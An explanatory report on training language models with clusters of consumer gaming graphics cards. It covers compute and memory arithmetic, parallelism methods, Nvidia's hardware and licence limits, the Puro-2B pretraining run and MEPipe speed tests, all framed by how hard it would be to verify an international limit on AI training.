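# Published AI training runs on clusters of gaming graphics cards

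## Gaming graphics cards and the demands of training

Manufacturers first designed graphics cards to draw the images in computer games. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which suits the same hardware. Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, sells them in two families. AI companies connect thousands of its data-centre accelerators, such as the A100 and the H100, to train language models. Nvidia sells its GeForce RTX cards, such as the 3090, 4090 and 5090, to people who play games.

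The division matters for efforts to limit AI training by international agreement. A treaty based on counting data-centre accelerators may miss millions of gaming cards, which a state might, in principle, use to train a model in secret. The seriousness of that risk depends on what the cards can do, and the obvious evidence is what people have already trained on them. The public record contains finished models, speed tests, fine-tuning demonstrations and runs over the internet. Judging these results requires knowing what training demands of a machine and where gaming cards fall short.

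### How much arithmetic training takes

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them over a very large body of text, usually billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning takes a model that someone has already pretrained and adjusts it further on much less text, so that it follows instructions, say, or does better at school mathematics. Engineers estimate the work in both cases with one formula:

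FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes four, because every layer needs one matrix product for the gradient of its weights and another for the gradient of its inputs. The formula omits attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, but attention adds little at ordinary text lengths. In the paper on *LLMQ*, a training program for consumer cards, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) counted 43.1 billion operations per token for a model of 7 billion parameters, with 39.2 billion in the layers' matrix products, 3.3 billion in the output layer and 0.6 billion in attention. The formula gives 42 billion.

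Pretraining a small model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion operations per second (165 TFLOP/s) in BF16, the 16-bit number format most common in training. One card would finish in a little over eight days at that rate, or about 17 days at half of it. Fine-tuning a model seven times as large on 10 million tokens takes only 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on the same card at half speed. A successful fine-tuning run on gaming cards is therefore very little evidence that anyone could pretrain the same model on them.

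### How much memory it takes

The fine-tuning run in that example has a different problem, because the model does not fit in memory. Ordinary mixed-precision training stores each weight twice, as a 2-byte working copy in BF16 and a 4-byte master copy in 32 bits. The master copy is needed because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. The gradient takes another 2 bytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two 4-byte running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, which together are called the optimizer state. The total is 2 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 16 bytes per parameter.

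A model of 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, more than the combined 96 GB of four 24 GB RTX 4090s. At the same rate, one 24 GB card has room for 1.5 billion parameters, a 32 GB RTX 5090 for 2 billion and an 80 GB H100 for 5 billion, with no memory left for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activations grow with the number of tokens a card handles at a time. Engineers can discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass, but this can take as much as one extra forward pass, which raises the computation from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

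Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and training can use less. Schultheis and Alistarh store the master copy and both averages in BF16, which reduces their combined size for a 7-billion-parameter model from 84 GB to 42 GB. They round values up or down at random, with the probability of rounding up proportional to the remainder, so that small updates are preserved on average. Fine-tuning methods that freeze the original weights, such as QLoRA, avoid most of the sixteen bytes per parameter.

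### Dividing the work between cards

A model that is too large for one card, or too slow to train on one, has to run on several, and the cards then have to exchange data. How much they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work, and it is one of the most important factors in training on gaming cards. For example, a model of about 1 billion parameters, with 24 layers that each represent a token as 2,048 numbers, might train on one server (a node) with eight RTX 5090s and update its weights after every half million tokens. Each update takes 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the eight cards would finish in 1.8 seconds at their peak rate.

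Under data parallelism, every card holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of the text. Before each update, the cards sum their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce. With the usual method, each of *n* cards sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradients, which comes to 3.5 GB here. The cards connect to the server through PCIe, which carries at most 64 GB per second in each direction, so the exchange takes at least 0.055 seconds, or about 3% of the arithmetic time. The amount sent depends on the number of parameters and not on the amount of text, so the exchange takes a smaller share of the time when the batch is larger. The drawback is that every card needs enough memory for the whole model.

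Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different cards. Neighboring cards exchange only the activations at the boundary between them, which are 2,048 numbers or about 4 KB per token, and gradients of the same size on the way back. For half a million tokens, that is roughly 2 GB in each direction, and a card can send one portion while it computes the next. However, cards are idle some of the time, because the last card cannot start until the first has finished some of its work. Engineers cut the batch into small pieces to keep every stage busy, but some waiting remains, and it increases if one stage has more work than the others.

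Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so the cards must combine partial results before the next step can begin. The standard scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 96 for the example's 24 layers. Each card would send about 340 GB per update, which would take more than five seconds over PCIe, about three times as long as the arithmetic. With a model this narrow, even eight H100s would spend longer communicating than computing. Wider layers improve the balance, because arithmetic grows with the square of the width while traffic grows only in proportion to it, but over a slow link the model must be much wider before the arithmetic takes as long as the communication. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, pretrained a model of 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University using data and pipeline parallelism,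 and left out tensor parallelism because of this communication load.

Sharding removes the duplication in data parallelism. Each card keeps only a slice of the optimizer state, the gradients or the weights. The best-known versions are ZeRO and FSDP. Slicing the optimizer state adds no traffic. Each card collects the summed gradients for its own slice, updates that slice and sends the new weights to the other cards, which in total moves as much data as an ordinary all-reduce. For the 7-billion-parameter model on eight cards, slicing only the master weights and the averages still leaves 38.5 GB on each card, too much for any GeForce card. Slicing everything reduces this to 14 GB, but each card must then fetch the other cards' weights for every forward pass and usually again for the backward pass. Sliced gradients also add traffic when a card sums them over several small batches before an update.

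Offloading moves part of the training state to the server's main memory, which is cheap and plentiful, but which the card can reach only over the PCIe link. The master weights and averages of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 84 GB at full precision. Once per update, an RTX 4090 needs about 2.6 seconds to bring them in and as long again to send them back. At the 2,700 tokens per second that Schultheis and Alistarh measured for such a model on one RTX 4090, an update on half a million tokens takes about three minutes, so the transfers add little time. They slow training noticeably when updates are more frequent, or when the activations and weights also have to be moved.

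### Utilization

All of these overheads keep a run below the chip's peak speed. The usual measure of the gap is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the useful arithmetic a run performs per second divided by the peak rate of its hardware. Useful arithmetic is the arithmetic that the model itself requires, which excludes work that a card repeats to save memory. Recomputation therefore lowers MFU even though the card is busy.

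The single-card test just mentioned shows the calculation. At 43.1 billion operations per token, 2,700 tokens per second make 116 TFLOP/s, and dividing by the RTX 4090's peak of 165 gives 70%. (Schultheis and Alistarh report 71%, from an unrounded token rate.) In FP8, an 8-bit format, the same card processed 4,300 tokens per second, yet the reported MFU fell to 61%. The reason is the denominator. The RTX 4090 multiplies FP8 numbers twice as fast as BF16 numbers, and a run that does 91% of its work in FP8 and the rest in BF16 has a combined peak of

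1 ÷ (0.91/330 + 0.09/165) ≈ 303 TFLOP/s

against which the 185 TFLOP/s achieved looks modest. Luo and colleagues weight the peak in the same way. A higher MFU thus does not mean a faster run, and percentages from different runs need converting before anyone compares them.

### The cards beside the accelerators

The figures below for the three gaming cards come from Nvidia's architecture paper for the RTX 50 series. Those for the accelerators, the A100 and H100, come from Nvidia's specifications for the large-server versions. The PCIe speeds are the totals given in Nvidia's technical introduction to the H100 (2022). Link speeds are the sum of both directions.

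| Card | BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71.2 | 24 | 936 | 64 (PCIe 4) | 350 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 (PCIe 4) | 450 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 (PCIe 5) | 575 |
| A100 80 GB | 312 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 (NVLink) | 400 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 (NVLink) | up to 700 |

The BF16 column gives dense speeds. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity, a feature that skips zeros when they fall in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training gets half that speed.

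By this measure, an H100 is equivalent to six RTX 4090s or just under five RTX 5090s. Schultheis and Alistarh price an H100 at $30,000 and an RTX 4090 at $2,000, so the buyer of an H100 pays fifteen times as much for six times the arithmetic, and small laboratories have therefore turned to gaming cards. However, gaming cards use more electricity for the same arithmetic. At peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt and an RTX 5090 about 0.36, so a cluster of RTX 5090s with the same nominal speed draws nearly four times the power, not counting the extra servers and cooling.

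NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators, is seven times as fast as the RTX 5090's link and fourteen times as fast as the RTX 4090's. The difference is smaller relative to computing speed. At peak, an H100 performs about 1,100 operations for each byte its link can carry, an RTX 5090 about 1,600 and an RTX 4090 about 2,600. The RTX 3090 has about the same ratio as the H100 because it computes slowly. It also accepted a bridge that joined two cards directly, which Nvidia dropped from later models. By this measure, a modern gaming card's link is slow for its computing speed, but not hopelessly so, although in practice the cards cannot use the link in the way this comparison requires.

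### Limits that Nvidia sets

The PCIe standard allows one card to write directly to another's memory. Luo and colleagues explain that Nvidia disables this on its GeForce cards, so data must be copied to the server's main memory and then to the receiving card. Making two copies over the same kind of link at best halves the speed. Between two RTX 5090s, they measured 31.5 GB per second in one direction, on a link with a limit of 64 GB per second. When all eight cards in a server summed their gradients, the effective rate was 14.75 GB per second. At that rate, the all-reduce in the example above would take 0.24 seconds instead of 0.055, or 13% of the arithmetic time.

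Traffic between servers is slow too, because Nvidia also reserves for its data-centre and professional products the feature that lets a network adapter read a card's memory directly. Luo and colleagues measured about 8.9 GB per second across three servers with 24 cards in total. At that rate, the example model's exchange would take 0.43 seconds, while its arithmetic, spread over three times as many cards, would take only 0.6 seconds. Adding gaming cards to a job of fixed size therefore soon stops being worthwhile. Processing more text between updates helps, and Luo and colleagues used 6.3 million tokens per update, compared with half a million in the example. But beyond a certain batch size, extra text stops helping the model to learn.

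Since data moving between the gaming cards must pass through the server's main memory anyway, Schultheis and Alistarh found it better to leave the sliced weights there. Each card uploads its slice once after an update, and the others read it as often as needed. Replacing Nvidia's standard communication library with their own transfer routines raised the speed of training a 14-billion-parameter model in FP8 on four RTX 4090s from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. Four professional L40S cards, which can exchange data directly, gained almost nothing from the same change.

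The other limit is that GeForce cards multiply 16-bit matrices at half speed when they accumulate the results in 32 bits, as training software normally does. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of small terms, and if the chip keeps the running total in 16 bits, the total soon grows so large that further terms are lost to rounding. Nvidia lists the RTX 4090 at 330.3 TFLOP/s for 16-bit inputs with 16-bit accumulation and 165.2 with 32-bit accumulation. For the RTX 5090, the figures are 419 and 209.5. Nvidia lists the A100 and the H100 at the same speed for both kinds of accumulation.

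Luo and colleagues call the restriction artificial, and the hardware specifications support this. Nvidia's architecture paper for its professional Blackwell cards describes the GB202 chip, which the RTX 5090 also uses. One of these professional cards, the RTX PRO 6000, reaches 503.8 TFLOP/s in BF16 with 32-bit accumulation, 2.4 times the RTX 5090's rate. The RTX 5090 uses 170 of the chip's 192 processing blocks, so a fuller chip could account for a gain of at most 13%. Even with some allowance for clock speed, a factor of about two remains, which matches the gap between the two accumulation rates.

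Third parties have lifted some of Nvidia's limits on their own machines, so a published speed does not always describe the card as Nvidia ships it.

### The GeForce licence

Nvidia also restricts where people may use the cards through the licence for its driver, the software a card needs to train anything. Under the version of 25 February 2025, people may use GeForce software only with GeForce or Titan hardware they own, and the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Other clauses forbid using the software for commercial hosting or circumventing its technical limitations. A breach ends the licence automatically. Another GeForce licence on Nvidia's website contains the same data-centre ban except for blockchain processing, a trace of the years when cryptocurrency miners bought gaming cards in bulk. A university may let its staff and students use the software over its own secure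 network, but neither licence defines a data centre, so it is unclear when a room full of servers becomes one.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lack of a widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090 to these terms. They therefore had to estimate a price, $0.31 per card-hour, by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. Some private providers confirmed similar prices, so some cards are available to rent without a public price. Luo and colleagues also withheld some technical details of their cluster because of the terms. A company that trained a model on several thousand gaming cards in a data centre would have reason not to publish the result, because doing so would document its own breach of contract with a supplier it probably depends on.

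The driver licence may not be the only reason that no run on thousands of gaming cards has been published. An organisation that can afford thousands of cards can often afford accelerators, which need fewer servers and much less power for the same work. But the lack of a published run is poor evidence that nobody has attempted one, and a government that had already decided to break a treaty would probably not be deterred by a driver licence.

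## A complete pretraining run on 96 gaming cards

The fullest published account of pretraining on gaming cards concerns Puro-2B, the 2-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University. Luo and colleagues trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens and published the result in August 2026. Its design is nearly the same as that of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the team's model card, *Puro 2B Base*, they borrowed only the design and started from random weights. They released the training code, the means of rebuilding the data and ten versions of the weights, so outsiders can test the model and repeat the run.

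The team began on 24 RTX 5090s and moved to 96 for the second phase with help from Yanfu Investments, an investment firm.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 | |
| Servers | 3 | 12 | |
| Tokens (billions) | 439 | 960 | 1,399 |
| Days of training | 10.4 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
| Card-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 | 22,514 |
| Median speed per card (TFLOP/s) | 238 | 192 | |
| Cost at $0.31 per card-hour | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |

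The usual formula gives the total arithmetic:

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 1.68 × 10²² FLOP

The measured speeds give almost the same figure. Multiplying each phase's card-hours by its speed gives 5.1 × 10²¹ and 1.14 × 10²², or 1.66 × 10²² in total, so the reported times, speeds and token counts are consistent. The 17.6 days are the card-hours divided by the number of cards, and they cover only active training, not any interruptions.

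### The servers and their network

Each server has two processors and eight RTX 5090s, four attached to each processor. A single adapter connects the server to the others at 400 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. The eight cards share that bandwidth, which is 50 GB per second in each direction, and four of them can reach the adapter only through the link between the two processors.

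The team trained with modified Nvidia software, which raised the communication rates, and published measurements for both the standard and the modified versions.

| Exchange | Standard software (GB/s) | Modified software (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Between two cards, one direction | 31.5 | 56 |
| Between two cards, both directions together | 32 | 111 |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.3 | 46.3 |
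| All-reduce, eight cards in one server | 14.8 | 27.3 |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 | 19.9 |

Luo and colleagues write that the same recipe also runs on standard software with slower communication, but they give no training speed for that case. The slowdown can be roughly estimated from the gradients, which take up 4 GB in BF16 for 2 billion parameters. At the rates for 24 cards, summing them takes about 0.4 seconds with the modified software and 0.9 seconds with the standard version. Each update of the weights took 12.9 seconds in the first phase and 4.1 seconds in the second, so the extra half-second would have slowed training by about 4% in the first phase and 12% in the second. This estimate assumes that the cards do nothing else during the exchange, which overstates the slowdown, and that twelve servers communicate as fast as three, which understates it. Either way,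 a run of this size did not depend on the modifications.

### Dividing the model

The team used only data and pipeline parallelism. In the first phase, twelve copies of the model, each split across a pipeline of two cards, processed different text. In the second phase, the team used 24 copies, each split across four cards. The longer pipeline left each card with a smaller part of the model and therefore fewer gradients to exchange.

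The team also changed how Megatron Core, Nvidia's software for training large models, places pipeline stages by default. They put all the stages of one copy of the model on nearby cards in the same server, so that the frequent small exchanges between stages took the shortest path. This placement matters much less in a data-centre system because the links inside each server are so fast.

The output layer was harder to place. It scores every token in the Qwen vocabulary, which has about 150,000 tokens. It therefore has about 300 million weights, six times as many as one of the model's 28 ordinary layers. It also runs in BF16, while most of the arithmetic in the ordinary layers runs in FP8 at up to twice the speed. With 14 ordinary layers on each of two cards, the first card would have spent much of its time waiting for the second. The team instead put 18 on the first card, and 10 plus the output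 layer on the second. On four cards the split was 9, 9, 9 and 1, with the output layer again taking the place of eight ordinary layers.

Balancing the work this way makes memory use uneven, since the first card now holds more layers as well as the table that turns tokens into numbers. The optimizer made this worse because it works best on whole matrices, so the team preferred not to slice them. The software therefore assigns whole matrices to cards by size, then fills the remaining space with slices of the other parameters. Luo and colleagues describe this as important for fitting the training state into the 32 GB of an RTX 5090.

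Each card processes two sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time. Processing more at once keeps the arithmetic units busier but needs more memory for activations. The team timed the main operations at different sizes and chose the smallest size beyond which speed stopped rising noticeably. A search through all the candidate configurations then found that the one predicted by this reasoning was the fastest. The team measured the speed with placement and balancing combined, but not what each contributed.

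### Why 96 cards were slower per card

In the first phase, that speed was 238 TFLOP/s per card, which is more than the RTX 5090's BF16 peak of 209.5 and would be impossible without FP8. By the team's count, 72% of the arithmetic ran in FP8 and 28% in BF16, so the combined peak is

1 ÷ (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s

and the utilization is 73%. For the second phase the paper reports only the speed of 192 TFLOP/s, which works out at 59% on the same basis. Four times as many cards made training about 3.2 times as fast.

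Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to Amdahl's law: as machines are added, the parts of a job that do not speed up take a growing share of the time. The number of cards quadrupled while each update still used 1,536 sequences, or 6.3 million tokens, so each card did a quarter as much arithmetic between exchanges. By the estimate above, summing the gradients took about 3% of the time for an update in the first phase and nearly 10% in the second.

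The pipeline also became less efficient. In the first phase, each pair of cards processed 128 sequences per update in 64 portions. With two equal stages, each card is idle for 1/65 of the time, or 1.5%. In the second phase, each group of four cards processed only 64 sequences per update in 32 portions, which raises the idle share to 3/35, or 8.6%. The added idle time and the gradients together account for about two thirds of the lost speed. Slower communication across twelve servers and imperfect balance between the stages may explain the rest.

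The extra cards made the run faster but more expensive. At the first phase's speed, 24 cards would have taken about 33 days and 19,200 card-hours to complete the whole run. The team finished in 17.6 days but used about 3,400 more card-hours, an increase of 18%.

### FP8 arithmetic

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so training software multiplies each group of numbers by a scale factor that brings them into a usable range. If one number in a group is unusually large, the others are rounded to a few widely spaced values. Smaller groups limit this effect, so the team followed a method the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for DeepSeek-V3 and gave a separate scale to every 128 consecutive activations and every 128 by 128 block of weights. The master weights, the optimizer state and the most sensitive operations stayed in 16 or 32 bits. Training used FP8 from the first update instead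 of starting in BF16.

Luo and colleagues trained five models of 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters twice, once in BF16 and once in FP8. At the largest size, FP8 was 1.36 times as fast. The theoretical limit for the full model is 1.56, the ratio of the two peaks, but converting numbers to 8 bits takes time, and the faster arithmetic is more often delayed by memory. FP8 also very slightly increased the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, by 0.0031 to 0.0039. About 2% more training would make up for that, reducing the net speedup to 1.34. The team estimates that the full run would have taken about 30,300 card-hours in BF16.

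### Optimizer and data order

The other improvements increased how much the model learned from each token and would help on any hardware.

For most of the weight matrices, the team replaced Adam with MuonH, a version of the newer optimizer Muon. Muon evens out each update so that no single direction in a matrix dominates. MuonH also fixes the size of every update relative to the matrix and then scales the matrix back to its original size. On the same five model sizes, ordinary Muon needed 1.19 times as much arithmetic as MuonH to reach the same loss. Leaving out one size at a time gave estimates between 1.17 and 1.28. These models were trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 700 for Puro-2B, so the gain may have been different in the full run.

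In the second phase, the team also ordered the text by quality. Many public datasets include a quality score for each document. The team sorted each scored dataset from worst to best and cut the whole collection into 376 blocks with about the same mixture of sources in each. Training normally shrinks its updates towards zero near the end, so the best text, which came last, would have had the least effect. For the last 29 billion tokens, the team therefore kept the updates at a constant size, and then averaged the weights of six late versions of the model to smooth out the resulting noise.

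On the team's 15 benchmarks, this recipe scored an average of 57.8, against 56.0 for the same text in random order. Luo and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that reaching 57.8 with shuffled text would cost 2.4 times as much, or $16,550. That estimate is sensitive to small errors, because the curve rises by only about one point for each doubling of second-phase spending, and the longest shuffled run used to fit it cost $6,890. An error of half a point in the score would change the estimated second-phase cost by about 40%. The team also tried two starting points for the final stretch and kept the one that did better on these same benchmarks. The other scored 56.8 after averaging, less than the 57.2 that sorted text had achieved without any special ending.

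Overlap between the training text and the benchmarks may also have contributed. According to the appendix on limitations, nobody checked the whole collection for test questions or near copies of them, and the highest-scored text, which came last, may contain more of them. There is some evidence, though, that the improvement is real. The team fine-tuned both versions on identical data, after removing any example that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question. The version trained on sorted text still led by 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and did better in all six paired comparisons.

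### Results against Qwen

The team used the same test procedure to compare Puro-2B with two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models that Alibaba released in 2024. The shorter Puro-2B run in the table used half as much text in the second phase and no sorting. The costs for the Qwen models are the team's estimates for rented H100s.

| | Qwen2-1.5B | Puro-2B, shorter run | Puro-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
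| Mathematics and code (4 tests) | 40.3 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge (11 tests) | 60.5 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| All 15 tests | 55.1 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 60.7 |
| Training cost | $84,300 | $4,370 | $6,890 | $216,800 |

The paper describes the final model as better than Qwen2-1.5B and approaching Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model is about midway between them, 2.7 points above the first and 2.9 below the second, with a third more parameters than either. The claim that the shorter run exceeds Qwen2-1.5B for $4,400 is weaker. Its 0.4-point lead comes entirely from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, on which it scored 41.1 against 31.7. On the other 14 tests, Qwen2-1.5B is slightly ahead on average, and it is clearly better at writing short programs.

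Still, the comparison leaves little doubt that the cards produced a normal, working model of its size. The scores show no sign of damage from the 8-bit arithmetic or the hardware. Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same design, scores 65.3, but the team's figures imply that Alibaba used about 22 times as much arithmetic to train it.

The gaming cards account for only a small part of the difference in cost. The estimated cost of Qwen2-1.5B is 19 times that of the shorter Puro-2B run. By the usual formula, Qwen2-1.5B took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP and the shorter run 1.1 × 10²², so Qwen2-1.5B required about six times as much arithmetic. Better data and methods helped the Puro-2B run use less. Each operation for Qwen2-1.5B also cost a little over three times as much. Part of that difference is due to FP8, because the estimate assumes that the H100s used BF16, although they can also use FP8.

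### What the $6,900 covers

Both cost figures are card-hours multiplied by $0.31, the five-year average that Luo and colleagues estimated from their own costs. A server with eight cards costs them 12,000 yuan ($1,763) per month, which over 720 hours is 2.08 yuan, or about 31 cents, per card-hour. The calculation counts only the hours the run used, which is reasonable if the cards are in use for other work the rest of the time. If a laboratory's cards stood idle for half of the five years, its hardware cost per hour of use would double.

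Using August 2026 rental prices, the team calculates that an RTX 5090 delivers about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. This comparison favors the gaming card because the H200's $4.00 per hour is a market price that includes the owner's profit, while the RTX 5090's 31 cents is an owner's cost. On the team's assumptions for the H100 ($3.25 per hour and 70% utilization in BF16), the arithmetic of the full Puro-2B run would have cost about $22,000, or about $16,000 if the H100 gained as much from FP8 as the RTX 5090 did.

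The paper states that its figures cover one successful repetition of the final recipe, starting with ready-to-use data. They exclude failed and exploratory runs, collecting and preparing the data, experiments to choose it, testing, fine-tuning and the researchers' labour. They also exclude networking, storage and the servers' processors. However, the 31-cent rate comes from the monthly cost of a whole server, so it is unclear how much of the server it already covers.

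The paper gives enough detail to price some of the excluded work. Besides the run that led to the final model, the team ran five other versions of the second phase on shuffled text, ranging from 60 to 960 billion tokens. Together with the shared first phase, these runs took about 54,500 card-hours, or $16,700 at the same rate. The small models used to test FP8 and the optimizer required another 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the main run's total. The team publishes no total for failed runs. It also used datasets that other organisations had filtered and scored, and part of the text is synthetic, so others paid some of the cost of the data.

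### The price of the card in 2026

According to the paper's title, a model of Qwen2-1.5B's quality can be trained "within $5090", a play on the name of the card. Within days, a single card cost that much, as TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) reported on 1 September. Nvidia's list price is about $2,000, but the median price in the United States was already $4,299 in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. In mid-September, the large American online shops had only cards from third-party sellers, mostly at $6,500 to $9,500. In Germany, the cheapest card cost more than €5,200, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Stock returned in November, but the cheapest air-cooled cards cost at least three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock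 returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Prices had begun to fall by the end of the month, as Schilling reported in *GeForce RTX 5090*.

Luo and colleagues do not state what they paid for their cards. Over five years of continuous use, every additional $1,000 per card adds 2.3 cents to the hourly rate and about $520 to the cost of the full run. The full run would cost $6,900 if the team paid the list price, about $9,000 if each card cost $6,000, and about $10,500 if each cost $9,000. The shorter run would cost about $5,700 with $6,000 cards, so the claim in the paper's title would no longer hold. Even then, the gaming cards would remain cheaper than H100s at the August rental rates.

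The larger change is in the money a buyer needs at the start, which spreading the cost over five years hides. The 96 cards cost $192,000 at list price and $576,000 at three times that price, before servers and networking. A group that could wait a month could manage with 24 cards, which cost $144,000 at the higher price. The $6,900 figure applies only to someone who already has the cluster or can rent one at cost.

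The 22,514 card-hours are a better guide to what a state could do than either dollar figure, because they do not depend on a card's price or assumed lifespan.

### Why the model is small

Puro-2B was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter. Researchers usually put the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of compute at around 20. At that ratio, the same 1.68 × 10²² FLOP would train a model of about 12 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens. Many companies also train small models for longer than this ratio suggests. One reason to do so is that a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. According to the appendix, the RTX 5090's memory and communication limits were also among the reasons for Puro-2B.

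Both limits would have been severe at 12 billion parameters. At the conventional 16 bytes per parameter, the training state alone for each copy of the model would fill the memory of six cards, about 190 GB. The gradients would grow from 4 GB to 24 GB and the arithmetic per token would grow in the same proportion, so the ratio between computation and gradient size would stay the same only if each update still processed millions of tokens. At 6.3 million tokens per update, training on 240 billion tokens would give the model fewer than 40,000 updates, compared with the 222,000 that Puro-2B received.

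Luo and colleagues therefore do not extend their results to larger models. Their cost curve shows how results change with lower spending on a model of 2 billion parameters, and they write that a larger model or more cards would need a new design for communication and memory. They mention that this could involve a smaller vocabulary or another way of dividing the output layer. A team with some of the same members had already run larger models on RTX 4090s using a pipeline method called MEPipe, but only in speed tests.

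## Speed tests on clusters of several servers

A speed test runs a training program for a few minutes to measure how long each update of the weights takes. The model doesn't need to learn anything, so the text can be meaningless. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few updates of a 1-billion-parameter model on random tokens and multiplied the time per update by the number of updates in a full run, which gave an estimate of 30 days on eight RTX 3090s. Because such tests cost very little, researchers have run them on models many times larger than Puro-2B.

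*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test on several servers of gaming cards. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used 64 RTX 4090s in eight servers. The cards in each server communicated over PCIe 4, and the servers over InfiniBand at 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of the speed of the Puro-2B network. The team tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, removing two layers from each to even out the work across the pipeline.

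### How MEPipe keeps the cards busy

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the team divided the layers among eight cards and ran eight copies of this pipeline in parallel. In the main test, each update used 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16 sequences per pipeline. If the cards process whole sequences, the last card waits seven steps for the first sequence to reach it, and the first card waits seven steps for gradients to come back. Every card is idle for a total of seven steps, so with 16 sequences it is idle for 7/(7 + 16), or 30%, of the time.

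The usual schedule also fills the memory of the early cards. A card must keep each sequence's activations until the backward pass for that sequence returns. The first card sends eight sequences forward before any come back, so it holds eight at once, while the last card can begin the backward pass immediately and holds only one. Since each card has an eighth of the layers, the first card's eight sequences take as much memory as one sequence would across the whole model. A longer pipeline does not help, because with 16 cards the first would have half as many layers but hold twice as many sequences.

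MEPipe cuts each sequence into slices, four in this case. Each token in a language model depends only on the tokens before it, so the first card can process tokens 1 to 1,024 and pass on the results while it starts on the next 1,024. Attention in a later slice uses intermediate results from the earlier ones, but slicing adds no traffic because these are already on the same card. Each pipeline now has 64 small pieces to process instead of 16 large ones, and the idle share falls to 7/(7 + 64), or about 10%.

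An earlier method, TeraPipe, also sliced sequences, but it completed the forward pass for the whole batch before starting the backward pass, so the cards had to store activations for all 16 sequences. MEPipe starts the backward pass as soon as the first sequence has gone through all eight cards, then alternates between forward and backward passes. The first card holds at most 11 slices at a time, each with 1/32 of a sequence's activations, so it needs about a third of the activation memory that the usual schedule does. If that is still too much, the schedule can delay some forward passes, which reduces memory use but increases idle time.

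Slicing slows computation because small matrix products use the card less efficiently. With eight slices instead of one, the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model ran 12.6% slower. The main alternative, context parallelism, does worse on these cards. It places the slices of a sequence on different cards, which then have to exchange data in every layer. In a test with an ordinary schedule and 32 sequences per update, spreading each sequence over two cards reduced the time per update from 3.6 to 3.2 seconds, but spreading it over four raised the time to 3.8 seconds. With four cards, the extra communication and smaller matrix products outweighed the reduction in pipeline idle time.

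The other part of the method separates the two matrix products in each layer's backward pass. The previous card in the pipeline is waiting for the gradient of the layer's inputs, but nothing needs the weight gradients until the update. MEPipe therefore queues the weight-gradient calculations, and each card does them one matrix product at a time when it would otherwise be idle. A card that postpones this work must keep the activations in memory for longer. The first card has the least memory to spare, so it computes its weight gradients immediately, and the later cards do most of the postponing. In a test with 64 sequences per update, the queue made training 9.4% faster.

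Sun and colleagues compared the complete MEPipe method with four existing schedules, each tuned for the cluster. With 128 sequences per update, it was 1.09 times as fast as the best of them at 7 billion parameters, 1.36 times at 13 billion and 1.22 times at 34 billion.

### Sixty-four gaming cards against 32 A100s

The team also timed the same models on 32 A100s in four servers, with NVLink inside each server and a network eight times as fast between them. In the tests on gaming cards, they ran 100 updates and averaged the last ten.

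| Model | 64 RTX 4090s: seconds per update | TFLOP/s per card | 32 A100s: seconds per update | TFLOP/s per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.17 | 112 | 3.22 | 220 |
| 13 billion | 5.85 | 116 | 6.13 | 221 |
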